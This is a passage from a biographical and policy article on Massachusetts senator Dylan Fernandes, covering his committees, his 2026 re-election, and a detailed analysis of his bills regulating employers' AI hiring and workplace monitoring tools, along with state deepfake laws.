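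He has been vice chair of two other committees, Cannabis Policy and Environment and Natural Resources, the second of which was also his last vice chairmanship in the House. His remaining committees are:

- Telecommunications, Utilities and Energy, where he also sat as a representative;
- Transportation, which is relevant to his plans for Cape rail service;
- Public Safety and Homeland Security;
- Intergovernmental Affairs.

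He served on Ways and Means in the House but no longer does. He has served on an energy infrastructure task force and two special commissions, one on sentencing guidelines in county houses of correction and one on fairness in the state's school building program.

Dylan Fernandes's most prominent claims as a senator concern local services, apart from the FAIR Act, his 2025 bill on employers' use of artificial intelligence. His campaign says that he passed legislation saving the Cape and Islands Mental Health Center and a South Shore children's hospital, and that he created a free transportation network for older people and veterans in Plymouth. The Plymouth network very likely dates from his Senate term, since he did not represent the town before 2025. The campaign gives no bill numbers for these claims and does not separate his part from that of other legislators.

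The same caution applies to his totals. The campaign says he has secured "hundreds of millions of dollars" in local funding for housing, child care and economic development. The Massachusetts Legislature's Senate biography credits him with tens of millions for his district during his eight years in the House. Both could be true if the larger figure includes his Senate term or money that many legislators worked to obtain. If the counts of 30 House laws and 40 laws overall use the same broad definition, about ten of those laws date from his first two years as a senator.

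### Re-election in 2026

MacRae ran for the seat again in 2026, her third straight attempt. This time she had no opponent in the Republican primary on September 1, and Fernandes had none in the Democratic primary. He received 25,206 votes, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *2026 State Senate Democratic Primary*, and she received 10,967, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *2026 State Senate Republican Primary*.

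Those primaries were an early sign that the district would be easier for Fernandes than it was in 2024. Compared with the 2024 primary, the number of Democratic ballots rose by more than a third, from 22,147 to 30,263, while Republican ballots fell slightly, from 14,550 to 13,905. Primary turnout is a rough guide, because voters may come out for other races on the same ballot, such as Keating's contest with Swallow.

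Fernandes won the general election on November 3. Newsradio 95 WXTK described both his victory and Cyr's as easy, although Cyr had no Republican opponent. Fernandes told the station that no issue facing the district or his generation was greater than the environment, and that he would keep supporting a move to renewable energy. His campaign also attacked his opponent over abortion, as it had in 2024. That October, its website called him the only candidate who supported reproductive freedom, which is the campaign's characterization of MacRae's views.

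Several things had changed in Fernandes's favor since 2024. He was now the incumbent, and MacRae lacked Muratore's base in Plymouth, where she had lost heavily to him in their primary. Democrats also did well elsewhere. In a neighboring part of southeastern Massachusetts, Democratic Senator Mark Montigny won nearly two-thirds of the vote, which Kushwaha (2026), in *Montigny handily beats GOP challenger McConnell for Senate seat*, tentatively linked to a nationwide "blue wave". Fernandes's easier win is therefore weak evidence that the district has become safe for him. His second Senate term begins on January 6, 2027.

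## His bills on artificial intelligence at work, and his record on deepfakes

Fernandes filed his first bill on AI at work in early 2023, at the start of his last House term, and his second in January 2025, two weeks after he joined the Senate. Both would limit the data employers can collect on workers and how much they can rely on software when they hire, discipline or fire people. Neither has become law.

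### The 2023 bill

Fernandes was the only sponsor of H.1873, *An Act preventing a dystopian work environment* (2023), a 39-page bill. It covered electronic monitoring tools, which are devices or programs that collect data on workers, and automated decision systems, which are software whose scores, rankings or recommendations assist or replace human decisions about people. Employers would have had to tell workers about each tool before using it, and a notice that the company "may" monitor people would not have counted. They would also have had to send workers a full list every year.

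The bill would also have required employers to obtain an impact assessment for each automated decision system, covering its errors, any discrimination, and its effects on workers' health, privacy and pay. An independent assessor would have had to consult workers, who could have commented anonymously and later asked the state to investigate an assessment they thought was defective. The state's Department of Labor Standards could then have demanded changes or banned the system. Employers would have been fined $20,000 for failing to submit an assessment and $5,000 a day for forbidden monitoring.

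The department would have received a stream of notices and assessments from every Massachusetts employer that used such tools, a heavy load for one agency. The joint committee on labor held a hearing in October 2023 and extended its deadline twice. It ended the bill on September 12, 2024, by putting it in a study order.

### What the FAIR Act covers

His 2025 Senate bill, *An Act fostering artificial intelligence responsibility* (S.35), is known as the FAIR Act. It drew six cosponsors, more than the first bill. Representative Tricia Farley-Bouvier, a Pittsfield Democrat, filed a nearly identical House version, H.77. The Massachusetts Legislature lists 26 cosponsors for that version, including Thomas Moakley, Fernandes's successor in the House.

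The FAIR Act defines an automated decision system as a program that uses AI, statistics or data analysis to produce an output that assists or replaces a human decision affecting people. Because this includes programs that only assist a decision, an employer cannot avoid the rules by having a manager approve each result.

The bill exempts programs that neither assist employment decisions nor materially affect people. Its examples include spam filters, antivirus software, calculators, spreadsheets and databases. It is unclear whether a spreadsheet would still be exempt if a manager used it to rank workers, because the bill lists spreadsheets as an example but ranking workers could count as assisting an employment decision.

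### Monitoring, notice and consent

Employers could use an electronic monitoring tool only if its main purpose was one of these six:

- helping workers do an essential part of their job;
- ensuring the quality of goods and services;
- assessing performance periodically, over at least a full day at a time;
- complying with employment law and other relevant laws;
- protecting workers' health and safety, or the security of buildings and networks;
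- administering wages and benefits.

These purposes are broad enough to cover most monitoring that employers do now, so the limits on method matter more. An employer would have to choose the least invasive method, monitor as few workers as possible and collect no data on them while they are off duty. Some practices would be illegal whatever the purpose, such as recording in bathrooms, break rooms or workers' homes, or using software that analyzes voices or emotions. Facial recognition would be legal only for security.

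The bill would require employers to give workers and job applicants written notice of what data they collect, when and why they collect it, and how long they keep it. Employers would also need written consent. The bill does not specify what happens to a worker who refuses. It protects people who believe in good faith that the monitoring is illegal, but it is unclear whether it protects those who object to legal monitoring. Many workers could therefore have to consent to keep their jobs.

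### Audits and human review

Before using a software tool for employment decisions, an employer would need an impact assessment from an independent auditor. The auditor could not have worked for, or had a financial interest in, the tool's developer or any company using the tool during the previous five years. The auditor would examine whether the tool measures job performance in a scientifically valid way, and whether it disadvantages people because of race, sex, disability or another protected trait. Fernandes had handled similar discrimination issues in the Attorney General's Civil Rights Division.

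The employer would have to repeat this assessment every year and submit at least a summary to a public registry. If the auditor found a discriminatory effect, the employer would have to stop using the tool until it had taken steps to fix the problem and explained them in writing. Monitoring tools would also need an assessment, but only before their first use.

An employer could not rely "primarily" on the output of even an approved tool to hire, promote, discipline, fire or set pay. A person would have to review the output, use independent judgment and consider other information, such as a supervisor's evaluation or the employee's work. The bill does not define "primarily", and courts would find it hard to measure how much the output influenced a manager. A supervisor who has already seen a low score from the tool may write an evaluation to match it.

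The bill tries to address this by requiring "meaningful human oversight". At least one reviewer must understand the tool and its latest assessment, have time to examine its results, and be authorized to dispute an output, run it again or recommend its rejection. The reviewer does not need the authority to reject an output outright, which is a gap if senior managers want to follow the software.

The bill would also ban employers from using a tool to predict a worker's or applicant's behavior, personality or any "other characteristic", which could have a larger effect than all this review. Read literally, the ban would outlaw much of today's hiring software, because a candidate's score is usually a prediction of how that person will perform. It is also hard to reconcile with the bill's audits, which are supposed to test whether tools validly measure the ability to do a job. The 2023 bill was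 clearer. It banned predictions about emotions and personality, but banned predictions about behavior only when they were unrelated to a worker's essential duties.

### Refusing an AI's instruction

The FAIR Act would protect a worker from punishment for refusing to follow an AI system's output, if all four of these conditions were met:

1. The worker uses independent judgment on the job, or needs a license or accreditation to do it.
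2. The worker has warned a supervisor or the employer that the output may cause harm, break the law or licensing rules, or defeat the employer's own goal, and the employer has not corrected it.
3. The worker refuses in good faith, with a reasonable belief, based on training or experience, that following the output would do harm.
4. The danger is too urgent to wait for the department to have the output corrected.

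A nurse would probably qualify after warning a supervisor that a dose recommended by software could kill the patient, and then refusing to give it. Most workers in routine jobs would fail the first condition. The fourth condition is also strange, because the bill creates no process for the department to correct an output.

### Lawsuits and state agencies

A worker who loses a job or suffers another penalty because of a violation could sue the employer, as well as its president, treasurer and responsible managers personally. A court would award restitution, liquidated damages of twice the restitution, compensation for other losses, and legal fees. The right to sue depends on an adverse employment action, so it would not clearly help someone whose employer monitored them illegally but did nothing with the data.

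The rules are stricter for state agencies in one respect, because an agency could not buy any automated decision system, or use one for public benefits or decisions that materially affect people's rights or welfare, unless a law specifically authorized it. Agencies would also need an impact assessment at least every two years and would have to stop using a system that produced biased results. The legislature would in effect have to approve each use in advance. That gives strong protection against a bad benefits system but could delay a useful one for years, because most bills move slowly.

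### An example: a warehouse worker's scanner

Suppose a warehouse worker's scanner logs every package, and software uses the data to rank the staff and mark the worker for dismissal.

Much depends on what the software counts. If it counts the minutes between scans, the scanner is a "continuous incremental time-tracking tool" under the bill. The warehouse could not fire the worker on the basis of that data except for egregious misconduct, such as deliberately endangering a coworker. If the software instead counts packages per day, the dismissal could be legal, but only if the warehouse had:

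- told the worker about the scanner and the quota, and obtained written consent to the monitoring;
- given at least ten business days' notice before using the ranking software;
- obtained the required audits of both the scanner tracking and the software;
- set a quota that was unlikely to cause injury or illness;
- had a qualified person check the data and weigh other evidence about the worker;
- disclosed the tool and the data behind the decision at least 30 days before the dismissal took effect.

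If the warehouse fired the worker mainly because of the software's ranking, the worker could sue. The rule on refusing an AI's instruction would not help, because the worker has not refused one.

### Changes since 2023, and drafting problems

| Subject | 2023 bill | FAIR Act |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a tool's output | Cannot be the sole basis for a decision, and the employer must corroborate it or ignore it | Cannot be the primary basis, and a person must consider other information |
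| Department of Labor Standards | Could forbid a tool after seeing its assessment | Receives assessments for a public registry |
| Money at stake | Set fines, up to $20,000 per violation, which workers could also sue to collect | Damages based on the worker's losses |
| Refusing an AI's instruction | No protection | Protection under four conditions |
| State government | Covered as an employer | Also needs legal authorization to buy or use many systems |

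The newer bill replaces "solely" with "primarily", which makes it look stricter, but it omits the earlier duty to ignore results that the employer cannot corroborate. The larger change is in enforcement, which would depend less on a state agency and more on auditors and workers' lawsuits.

The FAIR Act also needs better drafting. Most of its workplace rules apply to an "automated employment decision tool", a term it never defines. It refers to sections "one thousand twelve" and "one thousand thirteen", although its new chapter on employers has only seven sections. These numbers are very likely left over from another state's bill. One of the errors has practical consequences because employers must tell workers how to request a new evaluation under section one thousand thirteen, but no section creates that right.

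The rules on keeping data also conflict. Employers would have to delete monitoring data once it has served its purpose, but also keep records of it for three years. Lawmakers could fix these problems with amendments, but if the bill passed as written, employers' lawyers would have much to dispute.

### The hearing of September 2025

The joint committee on technology heard the bill on September 11, 2025. Fernandes argued for it in a union press release, Mulkerrin (2025), *Joint Committee on Advanced IT Hosts Hearing on bill to place guardrails*. He wanted to make sure that "employees aren't surveilled without consent, punished by flawed algorithms" or cheated of wages by faulty AI. He blamed corporate greed and said Massachusetts's tradition of protecting workers had to keep pace with the technology.

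Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Urge Caution on Massachusetts AI, ‘Bossware’ Bills* (2025) reported that evening that technology companies had urged caution. State House News Service's *Lawmakers eyeing regulation seem torn over AI risks, rewards* (2025) gives the fullest account of their argument. Brianna January of Chamber of Progress, an industry group, accepted that some regulation was necessary but warned that too much would drive away startups. She criticized New York's RAISE Act, which applies to companies that spend above a threshold on developing AI, because founders hope to grow past such thresholds. She also said that Colorado officials were having second thoughts about the state's AI law.

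January's New York example has little to do with the FAIR Act, which regulates employers that use AI and has no spending threshold. The objection would be better if it were about cost, because the bill has no exemption for small businesses. A ten-person company that used software to screen résumés would need an independent audit every year.

Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, the state's union federation, replied that businesses had made the same predictions about overtime and labor-rights laws, but their profits had still risen. That is a fair reason to distrust broad warnings, but it does not show that this bill's audits are affordable. Jim Durkin of AFSCME Council 93, a public employees' union, gave a more specific reason to act, saying that automated résumé screening was making it very hard for some applicants to get an interview. Another union leader complained that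 insurers were using AI to deny members' dental claims, a problem the FAIR Act would not solve.

Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts argued in the AFL-CIO's press release that AI can discriminate against applicants, enable unnecessary surveillance on and off the job, and make mistakes when it replaces human judgment. The bill addresses each of these concerns.

Supporters have sometimes described the bill inaccurately. The AFL-CIO's summary mentions a limit on relying "wholly" on automated systems, which is weaker than the bill's rule, and leaves out most of the conditions for refusing an AI's output. Lynch and two coauthors claimed in a CommonWealth Beacon opinion article that the bill would ban the collection of fingerprints and iris scans, but it would only restrict such data.

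The same article cited a study in which at least 94 percent of liberal, moderate and conservative participants wanted employers to disclose what data they collect. The participants had first discussed workplace surveillance among themselves. The Center for Democracy & Technology helped run the study and employs one of the article's authors. The study is decent evidence that disclosure is popular across party lines, but weaker evidence of support for the bill's costlier rules.

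### From a unanimous committee to Ways and Means

The committee's senators unanimously recommended the FAIR Act and four other AI bills in October 2025, according to Senator Mike Moore's *Massachusetts Senate Committee Advances Five AI Regulation Bills* (2025). The FAIR Act went to Senate Ways and Means on October 16 and stayed there. The House version was still in House Ways and Means in June 2026, according to the Massachusetts Legislature.

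In July 2026, Fernandes tried to attach the bill to a larger one, the approach that had worked for e-bikes and ocean acidification. He offered its text as amendment 183 to the Senate's economic development bill (Massachusetts Legislature, 2026). The amendment still referred to the missing section one thousand twelve, a year and a half after he first filed the bill.

The Senate passed the economic development bill on July 23 after two days of debate and about 600 amendments. Only five amendments received recorded votes, according to Progressive Mass' *MA Senate Passes Its Economic Development Bill. What Happened During the Debate?*, and Fernandes's was not one of them. The Senate's announcement, Will Brownsberger's *Economic Development Bill* (2026), highlights several adopted amendments on AI and robotics but not Fernandes's. Fernandes very likely withdrew his amendment or lost on a voice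 vote.

The Senate was willing to regulate AI in other ways. Its bill would require large AI developers to plan for catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and have outsiders test their systems for safety every four months. The FAIR Act was harder to pass, perhaps partly because it would affect employers across the state, while the Senate's rules would affect a handful of companies. Even the rules for developers were still in dispute that August, according to Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*.

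By September, the FAIR Act had not moved since the previous October, according to LegiScan's *Fostering artificial intelligence responsibility* (2025). Healy (2026) explained in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* that the legislature can now hold formal sessions after July 31 for bills in conference committee. The FAIR Act did not qualify because it had not passed either chamber. It could pass only in an informal session, and it will lapse if it does not pass by early January 2027.

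### Deepfakes

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. In June 2024, during Fernandes's last year in the House, Massachusetts made it a crime to share intimate images of people without their consent, including computer-generated ones. The House passed the bill without opposition, so the vote is weak evidence of his own views.

The Senate's July 2026 economic development bill included an amendment against AI-generated sexual abuse images of children, with up to ten years in prison for sharing them. The Senate adopted the amendment without recording how each senator voted.

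Fernandes's two AI bills do not regulate deepfakes, and other legislators filed the main bills on election deepfakes. Michael Moore's became *An Act to protect against election misinformation* (2025), which would ban knowingly or recklessly spreading certain false claims about voting or endorsements in the 90 days before an election with intent to mislead voters. It would apply whether or not AI produced the claim, and would exempt satire. Fernandes does not sit on the committee that approved it. Barry Finegold filed another Senate bill, S.2730, and the House passed its own bill in 2026, after Fernandes had left the House.
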